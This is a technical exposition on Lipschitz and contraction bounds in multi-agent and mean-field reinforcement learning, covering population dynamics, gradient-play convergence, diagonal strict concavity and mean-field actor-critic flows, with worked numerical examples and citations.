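With rewards between 0 and 1, S is at most 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 and L_μ = K_μ = 0.2, setting S to this crude upper bound gives S = 10 and a constant of (0.2 + 0.9)/0.1 = 11. If 10 per cent of the agents change state, Δ is 0.2 and the learner's value moves by at most 2.2.

A better estimate of S uses the other Lipschitz constants. Compare two states and let the agent take the same action in both. The rewards differ by at most L_s. The next-state distributions differ by at most K_s in ℓ1, so the expected next values differ by at most K_sS/2. The best action's value cannot differ by more than the largest difference for any one action, hence

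S ≤ L_s + γK_sS/2

S ≤ L_s/(1−γK_s/2)

The denominator is always positive because K_s can always be chosen to be at most 2. With L_s = 0.3 and K_s = 0.6, S is at most 0.3/0.73 = 0.41 rather than 10, and the constant falls from 11 to 2.37. The same movement of 10 per cent of the agents now changes the learner's value by at most 0.47.

The drop is large because K_s = 0.6 means the effect of the current state fades quickly. Two agents that take the same action from different states can be paired so that they land in the same state with probability at least 0.7, after which their expected future rewards are the same. Being in a bad state therefore matters for little more than one step. The refined constant's advantage grows with the horizon, and at γ = 0.99 the crude constant is 1,010 while the refined one is 24.

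This estimate of S is for optimal values. Under a fixed policy, the agent may take different actions in the two states, so the estimate also depends on L_a and K_a. In that case, S is at most (L_s + L_a)/(1 − γ(K_s + K_a)/2) when the denominator is positive.

No smaller constant works in general. Consider a game with states 0 and 1 in which agents have no choice of action. If a share m of the population is in state 1, an agent in state s receives reward 0.3s + 0.4m and moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.3s + 0.2m. This game has the constants used above. For example, raising m by 0.1 is an ℓ1 change of 0.2 and raises the reward by 0.04, so L_μ = 0.2. Holding m at 0.1 instead of 0 raises the value of state 0 from 0.74 to 1.21, and this difference of 0.47 is the largest the bound allows.

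Given only the sizes of the reward and transition changes, the tight version of the simulation lemma would allow the value to move by up to 1.86 here. The two results are consistent because the lemma must also cover games in which one bad step can eliminate all later reward, and a small K_s excludes those games.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2019), in *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games*, prove the bound in this form with a single constant L for the reward and a single K for the transitions, which reduces the formula to L/((1−γ)(1−γK/2)). Using single constants loosens the bound. In the example, L must be at least 0.3 and K at least 0.6, which gives a bound of 4.1 instead of 2.37.

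A bound on how far the optimal value moves does not limit how far the optimal policy moves. In the crowding game, when the share on the left falls from 51 to 49 per cent, the optimal policy reverses, but the optimal penalty is 0.49 both times. In *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020) call the Lipschitz property straightforward for optimal values and quite challenging for optimal policies.

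### Continuous states

When states are positions or other continuous quantities, the same argument works in W1. Let L_μ, K_μ and K_s now be constants with W1 as the distance between distributions, and let K_V be the Lipschitz constant of V_μ in the state. By duality, the middle sum is at most K_V times the W1 distance between the two next-state distributions, so

D ≤ (L_μ + γK_μK_V)/(1−γ) · W1(μ, ν)

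K_V ≤ L_s/(1−γK_s), provided that γK_s < 1

Hinderer (2005) studied Lipschitz value functions in Markov decision processes, and Asadi and colleagues proved the bound on K_V for a family of Bellman updates that includes the usual maximum. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* gives the same constant for optimal values. It also covers agents that minimize long-run average cost rather than a discounted sum. For these agents, the optimal average cost changes by at most the change in the one-step cost plus a Lipschitz constant times the W1 change in the transitions, with no factor of 1/(1−γ).

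The side condition can fail, as in the grid with obstacles. With γ = 0.9, L_μ = K_μ = 0.2 and L_s = 0.3, the constant in the bound on D grows from 3.0 at K_s = 0.5 to 7.4 at K_s = 1 and 56 at K_s = 1.1. It becomes infinite at K_s = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

Beyond that point, V itself can stop being Lipschitz. Suppose an agent's position x doubles at every step, so that K_s = 2, and its reward is the smaller of x and 1. An agent at 0 stays there and has value 0. An agent at 1/1,024 reaches 1 in ten steps and has value 3.92. If the others' behaviour nudges the learner from 0 to 1/1,024, its value rises by almost 40 per cent of the maximum. Smaller nudges have smaller effects, but the ratio of effect to nudge grows without limit, so V has no finite Lipschitz constant. This happens because the gap between the two agents doubles at each step while the discount factor shrinks it by only a tenth.

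Asadi and colleagues bound the value error of a learned model using the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the model and the true environment, so only one of the two has to be smooth. In the multi-agent case, it is enough for the learner's process to be smooth either before or after the others change. They show that their bound is exact when the next state is K times the current one, the model is off by a constant amount and the reward is linear. In that example, the errors add up to infinity if γK ≥ 1, because the rewards are unbounded.

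W1 predicts changes in value well only if nearby states have similar values. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 random ten-state processes, each with a random model, and compared the model's error with the resulting error in value. The W1 error tracked the value error more closely than total variation or KL divergence did when each state's reward was its index, but not when rewards were random.

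## How does a policy change spread through the population over time?

The bounds on a learner's value take the population change Δ as given. In joint learning, agents cause this change by updating their policies, and it builds up gradually. A new policy alters where agents go at the next step, and the altered population then influences every later step.

### One step of the population

Yardim and colleagues describe a single step with a population update operator Γ:

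Γ(μ, π)(s) = Σ μ(s′) π(a′ | s′) P(s | s′, a′, μ)

The sum over all s′ and a′ is the share of agents in state s one step later if the population is now μ and every agent follows π. The consistency condition of a mean-field equilibrium is Γ(μ, π) = μ.

Suppose the agents in the two-state game with transition probability 0.2 + 0.3s + 0.2m, where m is the share of agents in state 1, can now choose action 0 or 1, and the probability of moving to state 1 becomes 0.2 + 0.3s + 0.2a + 0.2m. The constants are then K_s = 0.6, K_a = 0.4 and K_μ = 0.2. If every agent plays action 1 with probability 0.95 in state 1 and never in state 0, m becomes 0.2 + 0.69m after each step. An evenly split population therefore has 54.5 per cent of its agents in state 1 after one step and eventually approaches 64.5 per cent.

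### The Lipschitz constant of one step

Yardim and colleagues prove that

‖Γ(μ, π) − Γ(μ′, π′)‖₁ ≤ L_pop ‖μ − μ′‖₁ + (K_a/2) ‖π − π′‖₁

L_pop = K_s/2 + K_a/2 + K_μ

where ‖π − π′‖₁ is the largest ℓ1 distance over states.

For the proof, let P_{π,μ}(· | s) be the next-state distribution of an agent in state s, averaged over its actions. Changing the policy, the crowd and the starting states one at a time splits the difference between the two updates into three sums over s:

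Σ μ(s) [P_{π,μ}(· | s) − P_{π′,μ}(· | s)]

\+ Σ μ(s) [P_{π′,μ}(· | s) − P_{π′,μ′}(· | s)]

\+ Σ [μ(s) − μ′(s)] P_{π′,μ′}(· | s)

In the middle sum, each agent's next-state distribution changes by at most K_μ‖μ − μ′‖₁, and averaging over agents cannot increase that.

The first sum is at most (K_a/2)‖π − π′‖₁, because the probability that moves between actions is half the ℓ1 change in the policy. The last sum has a factor of ½ for the same reason. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, prove more generally that if weights φ(e) add up to zero, the norm of the weighted sum of vectors g(e) is at most ½‖φ‖₁ times the largest distance between two of the vectors, because each unit of positive weight can be paired with a unit of negative weight.

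In the last sum, the weights are μ(s) − μ′(s). Two agents in different states have next-state distributions that differ by at most K_s if they act alike, plus at most K_a because the policy may prescribe different actions in the two states. Half of K_s + K_a gives the remaining terms of L_pop. (At this step, the proof by Yardim and colleagues prints K_s + 2K_a, but their own lemma gives K_s + K_a, which matches the constant they state.)

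Each term of L_pop bounds one way a change in the population affects the next population. Suppose that 10 per cent of the agents in the example move from state 0 to state 1, an ℓ1 change of 0.2. Because these agents start from a different state, the next population changes by up to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Because they now follow the policy for state 1, it changes by up to another 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. All agents also respond to the new population, which adds up to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The total is at most 0.14, or 0.7 times the original change. If the policy is the same in every state, the second effect disappears and the factor falls to 0.5.

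### The long run

If L_pop is below 1, then for any fixed policy π the map μ → Γ(μ, π) is a contraction. By Banach's theorem, π has exactly one long-run distribution μ_π, and the population approaches it from any starting distribution. After n steps the distance to μ_π is at most 2 · L_popⁿ, which drops below 0.01 within 15 steps for L_pop = 0.7 and within 104 steps for L_pop = 0.95.

The bound on one step also limits how far the long-run distribution moves when everybody switches from π to π′. Since Γ leaves each long-run distribution unchanged under its own policy,

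‖μ_π − μ_π′‖₁ = ‖Γ(μ_π, π) − Γ(μ_π′, π′)‖₁ ≤ L_pop ‖μ_π − μ_π′‖₁ + (K_a/2) ‖π − π′‖₁

‖μ_π − μ_π′‖₁ ≤ K_a/(2(1 − L_pop)) · ‖π − π′‖₁

With K_s = 0.6, K_a = 0.4 and K_μ = 0.2, L_pop is 0.7. A policy change of 0.1 then changes the population by at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 after one step and by at most 0.02/0.3 = 0.067 in the long run. In the example game, everybody's policy changes by 0.1 in ℓ1 distance in each state if they raise the probability of action 1 from 0 to 0.05 in state 0 and from 0.95 to 1 in state 1. The share in state 1 then rises from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent after one step and to 67.7 per cent in the long run. This long-run ℓ1 change of 0.065 is close to the limit. The value constant for these K_s and K_μ is 2.37, so the learner's optimal value changes by at most 0.16.

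The same policy change has a much larger long-run effect when the response to the crowd is stronger. If K_μ is 0.45, L_pop is 0.95 and the long-run bound is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, six times as large. For example, suppose the probability of moving to state 1 is 0.02 + 0.3s + 0.2a + 0.45m, where the smaller first term keeps it below 1. The same policy change then raises the long-run share in state 1 from 33 to 50 per cent. Measuring the population one step after the change would show almost none of this, because the effect on the next step is still only 0.02.

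### Growth over a finite horizon

Games with a start and an end don't need a long-run distribution, and the bound on one step applies whatever the size of L_pop. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, apply it repeatedly to policies that may vary over time. If two populations start out identical and their policies at step i differ by δᵢ, the populations after n steps differ by at most

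(K_a/2) · Σ L_popⁿ⁻¹⁻ⁱ δᵢ, summed over i = 0, …, n − 1.

If every δᵢ is the same δ, this is (K_a/2) · δ · (L_popⁿ − 1)/(L_pop − 1). For K_a = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the population change is:

| Steps | L_pop = 0.7 | L_pop = 0.95 | L_pop = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.149 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.519 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.257 | 3.73 |
| Long run | 0.067 | 0.4 | no bound |

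The ℓ1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so with L_pop = 1.2 the bound is uninformative from the 17th step on. If the policies differ only at the first of the 20 steps, the final bound is 0.64 for L_pop = 1.2 but about 0.00002 for L_pop = 0.7. Early policy changes therefore dominate the bound when L_pop is above 1, but their effect on the population fades when it is below 1.

L_pop can overstate the growth. In a game with deterministic moves, K_s and K_a can both be 2, which makes L_pop at least 2. But if the transitions do not depend on the population, then, as Yardim, Goldman and He point out, the update only multiplies the population by a fixed matrix of probabilities, which never increases the distance between two populations. No two next-state distributions differ by more than 2, so one can replace K_s/2 + K_a/2 by 1 whenever it is larger. The growth factor per step is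 then at most 1 + K_μ, so the distance can grow only if the transitions depend on the population.

### Two stable patterns under one policy

Yardim, Goldman and He construct a six-state system in which this growth does occur. Agents start on the left or the right. In each two-step round, they choose one of two actions and then go left or right, with probabilities that depend on how many agents are on each side, not on the action. Near an even split, a small majority on one side makes agents much more likely to move to that side. An exactly even population stays even, but an imbalance grows about fivefold per round until everybody is on one side. In a finite group of agents, the first imbalance arises by chance.

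In a two-state version, the probability of going right is 0 if fewer than 40 per cent of agents are on the right, 1 if more than 60 per cent are, and linear in between. If 50.1 per cent of agents start on the right, the share grows to 50.5, 52.5, 62.5 and then 100 per cent. If 49.9 per cent start there, everybody ends up on the left. Both outcomes are stable under the same policy. K_μ is 5 here, so L_pop is far above 1, and the formula for the long-run sensitivity does not apply because the policy has no single long-run distribution. If actions had even a slight effect on the moves, a brief change of policy could tip an evenly split population to one side, and returning to the old policy would not bring it back.

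The stationary population need not be unique when L_pop = 1. Suppose that each agent copies the state of a randomly chosen agent with probability λ and otherwise stays where it is. Then K_s/2 = 1 − λ and K_μ = λ, so L_pop = 1, and every population is stationary. *On ergodic properties of nonlinear Markov chains and stochastic McKean-Vlasov equations* (Butkovsky, 2013) uses a similar two-state chain, but limits the switching probabilities so that an agent can always reach either state. An ordinary Markov chain with that property has only one stationary distribution, but in Butkovsky's chain, for suitable limits and λ = 0.4, any split with between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of agents in each state is stationary.

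This example illustrates a general threshold. Suppose the next-state distributions of any two agents, whatever their states and the populations they face, are at most 2(1 − α) apart in ℓ1. Butkovsky proves that if K_μ ≤ α, the population approaches the same long-run distribution from any start. For every K_μ above α and up to 1, some chain has several long-run distributions.

A population can also cycle under a fixed policy. In another of Butkovsky's examples, an agent's probability of going to state 1 is the share of agents now in state 2, within limits that keep it away from 0 and 1. A 70–30 split becomes 30–70, then 70–30 again, and keeps alternating. The even split is the only stationary distribution, but a population that starts with an uneven split never settles there. The crowding game can alternate in the same way, but there it happens because agents keep switching to best responses.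 *Nonlinear Markov Chains with Finite State Space* (2020) reports similar periodic behaviour in continuous time, where at least one stationary distribution always exists.

### How demanding is the condition?

Yardim and colleagues require L_pop < 1, which makes the update a contraction under every policy, including policies no sensible agent would use. The condition fails whenever agents can stay put with certainty in two different states, because the policy "always stay" preserves every distribution over those two states, so the update is not a contraction under any distance. For example, a road network where vehicles can park in more than one place fails the condition even if traffic has no effect on where vehicles go.

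Versions of the requirement are common in the mean-field literature. Guo and colleagues assume d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1, where d₃ is the Lipschitz constant of the update in the population, and d₁ and d₂ describe how policies respond to the population and affect it in turn. Yardim and colleagues point out that this implies d₃ < 1, since all three constants are positive. Wang (2026), in *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches*, requires a similar inequality only along the policies that the algorithm selects. Wang calls the assumption "standard and inevitable", but the same remark lists about a dozen papers that obtain convergence under weaker conditions.

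Akbaş and colleagues replace K_s/2 + K_a/2 with 1 − ε, where ε is the total next-state probability guaranteed for every state, action and population. In the example game, an agent always has at least a 0.2 chance of moving to state 1 and a 0.1 chance of moving to state 0, so ε = 0.3. Their theorem uses a single Lipschitz constant for how the transitions depend on state, action and population, and requires it to be below ε. In this game the constant must be at least 0.6, so the theorem does not apply, although L_pop is only 0.7.

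Monotonicity can guarantee a unique long-run distribution without any contraction. Light (2023), in *Invariant Distributions in Nonlinear Markov Chains with Aggregators*, studies populations that affect agents through a single number h, such as the expected waiting time in a queue. Suppose that a higher h pushes agents towards lower states, that agents who start higher tend to end higher, that h rises when the population shifts upwards, and that each fixed h has one long-run distribution. If the population had two long-run distributions, they would have different values h < h′. The one with h′ would lie lower, because a higher h pushes agents down, but then h′ could not be greater than h, which is a contradiction. The argument holds however strongly agents respond to the population, but it does not guarantee that the population converges to the long-run distribution, as Light shows with a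 two-state chain.

Cui and Koeppl avoid the contraction by assuming an oracle that returns a policy's long-run distribution, and that this distribution is Lipschitz in the policy. Such an oracle may be hard to build, because Yardim, Goldman and He prove that even approximating the long-run distribution of one fixed policy is PPAD-complete in general. This is the same complexity class as computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with several players, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

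## How far can one learner's gradient move, and when do gradient learners settle?

A gradient learner follows the slope of its value, and a bound on the value does not limit that slope. In the crowding game, for example, a small shift in the population can reverse the direction of improvement without changing the optimal penalty.

### Where the other agents enter the gradient

Let Jᵢ be agent i's value averaged over the starting states, and let the agent adjust each probability πᵢ(aᵢ | s) directly. *Gradient play in stochastic games* derives the slope for each probability:

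∂Jᵢ/∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = w(s) · Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)

Here w(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, which sums to 1/(1−γ) over all states, and Q̄ᵢ is the agent's Q-value in its induced decision process. Making a good action slightly more likely raises the expected return at every visit to the state, so the two factors multiply.

The other agents' actions affect Q̄ᵢ by changing rewards and transitions, and affect w by influencing which states come up. In the two-state game between a row agent and a column agent, only Q̄ᵢ can change, because the states alternate regardless of the agents' actions. Starting from state 0, w is 5.26 for state 0 and 4.74 for state 1. When the column agent's probability of its first action rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the row agent's gradient in favour of its own first action goes from −5.26 to 5.26 in state 0 and from 11.8 to −2.4 in state 1. The gradient changes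 sign in both states, so the row agent has to unlearn what it was learning.

Both factors, w and the Q-value, change in the lever game if the learner can pull the lever too. Suppose the learner never pulls it, there is one opponent, and γ = 0.9. While the opponent also leaves the lever alone, w is 10 for the state in which nobody has pulled it. The Q-value is 10 for leaving the lever and 0 for pulling it, so the gradient in favour of leaving it is 10 × 10 = 100. If the opponent starts to pull it with probability 0.01 per step, w falls to 9.17, the Q-value of leaving it falls to 9.08, and the gradient falls to 83.

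### Bounding the change

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the learner keeps its policy and that the others' joint policy changes by a total variation distance of at most δ in every state. Write w′ and Q̄′ for the new quantities. The change in the gradient splits into two parts:

wQ̄ − w′Q̄′ = w(Q̄ − Q̄′) + (w − w′)Q̄′

For the first part, the bound on one learner's value also applies to Q̄, so Q̄ changes by at most δ/(1−γ)². Summing over states multiplies this by the total of w, which gives a bound of δ/(1−γ)³.

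For the second part, the visits satisfy w(s′) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ w(s)P(s′ | s), where ρ is the starting distribution and P(s′ | s) is the transition probability under everyone's current policies. The others' change moves each next-state distribution by at most 2δ in ℓ1 distance. Subtracting the equation for w′ from the one for w gives

‖w − w′‖₁ ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ) + γ‖w − w′‖₁

‖w − w′‖₁ ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ)²

Q̄′ lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Because the probabilities in a state must add up to 1, subtracting the same number from every action's slope in that state has no effect on the learner's update. One can therefore measure Q̄ and Q̄′ from the midpoint 1/(2(1−γ)), which leaves no value further than that from zero. The second part is then at most γδ/(1−γ)³, and the total change is at most

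(1+γ)δ/(1−γ)³

This adds up each state's largest change for any action. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01 the bound equals 19, so the gap between two actions' slopes can change by at most 38. In the lever game the gap changes by 17. For small δ the game's change is (1+γ)δ/(1−γ)³, exactly half of what the bound allows for a gap, so a tighter proof could not remove the factor of 1/(1−γ)³. A bound on the change in values has only two factors of 1/(1−γ). The third appears because the gradient multiplies the change in a value by the expected number of times the learner will use that value.

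### Joint smoothness and the step size

When all agents update at once, the relevant constant is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient in the joint policy, with both changes measured in ordinary Euclidean distance. Let Aᵢ be the number of actions of agent i. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Gradient play in stochastic games* gives the constant

2(A₁ + … + A_n)/(1−γ)³

for every agent's gradient in any stochastic game with n agents. It grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, although the number of joint actions grows with their product.

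Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, give a similar constant, 2nγA_max/(1−γ)³, where A_max is the largest number of actions any agent has. Their proof bounds how an agent's gradient responds to its own policy and how it responds to another agent's. The terms of the second bound add up to 1+γ, but the paper has 2γ, so the printed constant is too small. At γ = 0 it is zero, which would mean that in a one-step game no agent's gradient depends on what the others do. It is too small by a factor of 1.5 at γ = 0.5 and only 1.005 at γ = 0.99. The constant in *Gradient play in stochastic games* has 2 instead of 2γ, so it is large enough.

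Both papers use the reciprocal of the constant as the step size. For two agents with two actions each, the step size (1−γ)³/(2ΣAᵢ) is 0.125 at γ = 0, 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ at γ = 0.9 and 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.99.

A step this small guarantees convergence only in Markov potential games. These games have a potential, a single function Φ of the joint policy that changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Each agent's gradient is therefore its part of the gradient of Φ, so the agents together perform gradient ascent on Φ. If the step size η is at most the reciprocal of the Lipschitz constant of Φ's gradient, every joint step raises Φ by at least the step's squared length divided by 2η. Since Φ is bounded, the squared lengths of all the steps have a finite sum, so the steps must shrink towards zero and the agents cannot keep cycling.

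This can take a long time. The bound in *Gradient play in stochastic games* on the number of steps is

64M²(Φ_max − Φ_min)|S|ΣAᵢ/((1−γ)³ε²)

where M measures how much the visits to a state can vary between policies, and ε is the root mean square, over the run, of the most any agent could gain by deviating. For two agents, two actions each, two states, γ = 0.9, a potential that ranges over 10 and the most favourable M of 1, reaching ε = 0.1 takes up to 512 million steps.

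Games in which all agents share one reward are Markov potential games. So are games in which each state on its own is a potential game and no action affects the transitions. Leonardos and colleagues show that the second condition on transitions matters. In one of their examples, agent A receives 2 per step in state 0 and agent B receives 2 per step in state 1, whatever they do, and the state switches exactly when their actions differ. Each state on its own is a potential game because the actions do not affect the rewards, but the agents want to be in different states. Whatever deterministic policy one agent follows, the other can choose actions that move play to its preferred state and keep it there. The game therefore has no equilibrium in deterministic policies, and since every Markov potential game has one, this game is not a Markov potential game.

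Within this class, the theory permits only very small steps. Leonardos and colleagues trained eight agents that each choose one of four locations. Agents earn more when they share a location, but if more than four gather in one place, everyone's reward drops until the group spreads out evenly. With γ = 0.99, the theory allows a step size of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The experiments used 10⁻⁴, more than 6,000 times as much, and all ten runs reached the expected equilibrium. Runs with a step size of 10⁻³ did not reach it consistently, so the step size does have a limit, but it is far higher than the worst-case constant implies.

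For other stochastic games, *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves a local result about strict equilibria, where every agent would lose by any deviation. All of these are deterministic. Let Δ be the smallest gap, over agents and states, between the slope of the equilibrium action and that of the next best. If every agent's policy starts within an ℓ1 distance of

Δ(1−γ)³/(8n|S|ΣAᵢ)

of the equilibrium in every state, the gradients there differ so little from those at the equilibrium that each agent's equilibrium action keeps a lead of at least Δ/2. Its probability rises at every step and reaches 1 after finitely many, whatever the step size. For the two-agent game above with Δ = 5, the guaranteed neighbourhood has a radius of 0.00004.

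The same paper proves that gradient play can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, provided that every policy has a positive chance of visiting every state. It is harder to determine whether the learners stop at all.

### Own curvature against cross-effects

A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a gradient changes but ignores the direction of the change, and a small game shows how much the direction matters. Two agents choose numbers x₁ and x₂, and agent i's payoff is

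uᵢ = −(a/2)xᵢ² − b·xᵢxⱼ, with a > 0

Agent i's gradient is −axᵢ − bxⱼ. Its own curvature a pulls it back towards zero, and the cross-effect b means that a unit increase in the other agent's number xⱼ changes its gradient by −b. Both agents choosing 0 is an equilibrium. If both take gradient steps of size η, each step multiplies x₁ + x₂ by 1 − η(a+b) and x₁ − x₂ by 1 − η(a−b). For small η, both factors lie between 0 and 1 exactly when |b| < a.

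With a = 1, b = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the factors are 0.85 and 0.95, and the agents settle. With b = 1.5, the second factor is 1.05, so a difference of 0.01 between the agents grows to 1 in 95 steps. Each agent still has a single best response to anything the other does, but each reacts too strongly to the other. If the numbers must stay between −1 and 1, one agent ends up at −1 and the other at 1, which is also an equilibrium.

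With N agents, let each payoff contain the cross term for every other agent, and let c be the absolute value of b. The sign of b now matters. If b is negative, a rise in one agent's number makes higher numbers more attractive to the others, and their reactions add up. If b is positive, the rise makes lower numbers more attractive to them, as in the crowding game, and their reactions partly cancel.

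| Interaction | Settles under small steps if | Step size must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| N agents, b negative | (N−1)c < a | 2/(a + c) |
| N agents, b positive | c < a | 2/(a + (N−1)c) |
| Two agents, opposite signs of b | always | 2a/(a² + b²) |

With 11 agents and a = 1, a negative b must be smaller in size than 0.1, while a positive b can be anything below 1 but needs shorter steps. At b = 0.5 the step-size limit is 1/3, and above it all 11 agents overshoot together, first to one side and then to the other, like the agents in the crowding game. A condition based only on the size of the cross-effects would require (N−1)c < a in both cases.

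In the last row, agent 1 tries to move away from agent 2, while agent 2 tries to move towards agent 1. The pair spirals around the equilibrium, and each step multiplies the pair's distance from it by √((1−ηa)² + η²b²). The distance shrinks exactly when η < 2a/(a² + b²), which is 0.0198 for a = 1 and b = 10. With these values, the distance shrinks by 0.5 per cent per step at η = 0.01 and grows by 7 per cent per step at η = 0.05.

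If a = 0, no step size makes the learners settle at the equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Let x and y be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed ½. Their payoffs are 4xy and −4xy. Each payoff is linear in the player's own variable, so a = 0, and every gradient step takes the players further from the equilibrium until they reach the edge of the allowed range.

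With three agents, own curvature and short steps are not always enough to make the learners settle. Suppose that agent 1's payoff contains the cross term with agent 2, agent 2's with agent 3 and agent 3's with agent 1, all with the same positive b. If b > 2a, their numbers spiral outwards from the equilibrium at any step size, unless all three start equal. With a = 1, b = 3 and η = 0.01, the spiral grows by about 0.5 per cent per step. Confining the numbers to the range from −1 to 1 creates no other equilibrium where the agents could settle.

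### Diagonal strict concavity

A single condition covers all of these cases. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that a game has exactly one equilibrium if its payoffs satisfy a property now known as diagonal strict concavity. Let gᵢ(x) be the gradient of agent i's payoff in its own strategy when the joint strategy is x. The condition is that, for any two different joint strategies x and y,

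Σ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0

The condition requires that when the joint strategy moves from y to x, the agents' gradients change, on balance, against the move, so Σ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0 whenever x ≠ y. There can then be at most one equilibrium. If x and y were two different equilibria, no agent could gain by moving from its part of x towards its part of y, so Σ gᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0. Likewise Σ gᵢ(y) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0, and subtracting the second inequality from the first contradicts the condition.

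Rosen also modelled players outside equilibrium with differential equations for the rate at which each changes its strategy. For learners that take discrete steps, suppose that the sum is at most −m‖x − y‖² for some margin m > 0 and that the joint gradient has a Lipschitz constant L. Expanding the square shows that one step of size η multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most

1 − 2ηm + η²L²

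This is below 1 when η < 2m/L². In the chasing pair, m = a and L² = a² + b², which gives the limit in the table. A larger Lipschitz constant L requires shorter steps, and no step is short enough to meet the condition unless the margin m is positive.

To test the condition, one can collect the derivatives of all the gradients in a matrix G and check that G + Gᵀ is negative definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are below zero. The encyclopedia article *Concave game* gives this test and Rosen's more general version, in which each agent's term in the sum has a positive weight. The weights help when the agents influence each other unequally. For example, if a = 1 and the cross-effect is 3 in agent 1's payoff and 0.1 in agent 2's, the condition fails without weights but holds with a weight of 0.1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. In general, suitable weights exist for two positive cross-effects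 whenever their product is below a². The product measures the strength of the whole loop from one agent to the other and back, so a learner that reacts strongly to a partner who hardly reacts can still settle. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends the property to show that the Nash equilibrium is unique in some further concave games.

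Reinforcement learners rarely meet the condition on their own. In a one-step game with finitely many actions, an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. If x and y differ only in that agent's policy, its gradient is the same at both, so the sum is zero instead of negative. In longer games the sum can be positive. In the lever game with a passive opponent, for example, a learner that leaves the lever alone with probability p has the value p/(1 − γp), which curves upwards. At p = 1 and γ = 0.9 its second derivative is 1,800, which is large and has the wrong sign for the condition.

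### Linear-quadratic games

Own curvature is easier to obtain in linear-quadratic games, a standard test case with continuous states and actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's actions, each player's cost is quadratic, and each player's policy is a matrix that turns the state into an action. Even in these games, gradient learning is not guaranteed to converge. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) shows that they are not convex games, so Rosen's theory does not apply directly. Still, every player's gradient vanishes only at Nash equilibria, so learners that stop have reached one.

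Mazumdar then gives sufficient conditions under which gradient play avoids the equilibria, and generates a large number of games that meet them. In simulations of these games, the players ended up in limit cycles, repeating the same loop of policies indefinitely. Averaging the policies over the loop, a common remedy for cycling, did not produce an equilibrium either. The result covers games with general payoffs and players who update simultaneously. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves that two players with exactly opposed interests converge to the equilibrium from any start when they update in sequence as leader and follower. If the leader uses the natural gradient, which is rescaled to suit the policy space, the error shrinks more slowly than exponentially. If the leader uses a quasi-Newton update, which also takes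 curvature into account, the error shrinks quadratically.

### A gradient flow for a whole population

In a mean-field game, the population has to be learned alongside the policy. *Learning Mean-Field Games through Mean-Field Actor-Critic Flow* (Zhou, Zhou and Hu, 2025) analyses a method in which three components change continuously during training: the control (the agents' policy), an estimate of its value function, and an estimate of the population's path from time 0 to time T. Each agent's state follows a stochastic differential equation, and agents minimise a cost. The drift and the noise are Lipschitz in the population, with constant K in W2 distance. The constant for the running cost also grows with the size of the state and the control.

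The control follows its own gradient, which depends on ∇V, the slope of the value function with respect to the state. If an agent chooses its velocity α and its running cost is |α|²/2 plus a term for its position, α changes at a rate proportional to −(α + ∇V). The visit counts w do not appear in this update because the method measures the gradient relative to how often each state comes up. The population then affects the update mainly through ∇V. The estimator learns the value at time 0 and the slope. The slope times the noise coefficient describes how the value responds to random shocks, and the estimator's error includes mistakes in this product.

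Let E_a be the excess cost of the current control over the best response to the current population, E_c the squared error of the value estimate, and E_p a weighted squared W2 distance between the population estimate and the population that the control produces. The three components move at speeds β_a, β_c and β_p. Zhou and colleagues prove that the errors change at rates of at most

E_a: −c_aβ_aE_a + C_aβ_pE_a − ½β_aG² + ½β_aK²S²

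E_c: −c_cβ_cE_c + (C_c/β_c)(β_p²W² + β_a²G²)

E_p: −c_pβ_pE_p + C_p(β_a²/β_p)G²

where G is the size of the control's estimated gradient, S is the error in the slope, W² is the sum of the squared W2 distances along the path and at time T, and the letters c and C with subscripts are positive constants. Each line starts with a term that shrinks the error at an exponential rate. The terms that follow include the disturbances from the other components. The second line contains the W2 bound on the moving target: the population moves at a speed proportional to β_pW, and the value and its slope change at most in proportion to that. The faster the estimator, the less it lags behind, which is why the disturbance is divided by β_c.

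The total error is the sum of E_a, E_c and β_p/(4β_aC_p) times E_p. The third line then contributes ¼β_aG², and the second contributes at most as much if β_a/β_c ≤ 1/(4C_c), so the −½β_aG² in the first line cancels both. If the estimator is fast enough and the population slow enough relative to the control, the shrinking terms outweigh the remaining disturbances, and the total error falls exponentially at a rate of at least half the smallest of c_aβ_a, c_cβ_c and c_pβ_p.

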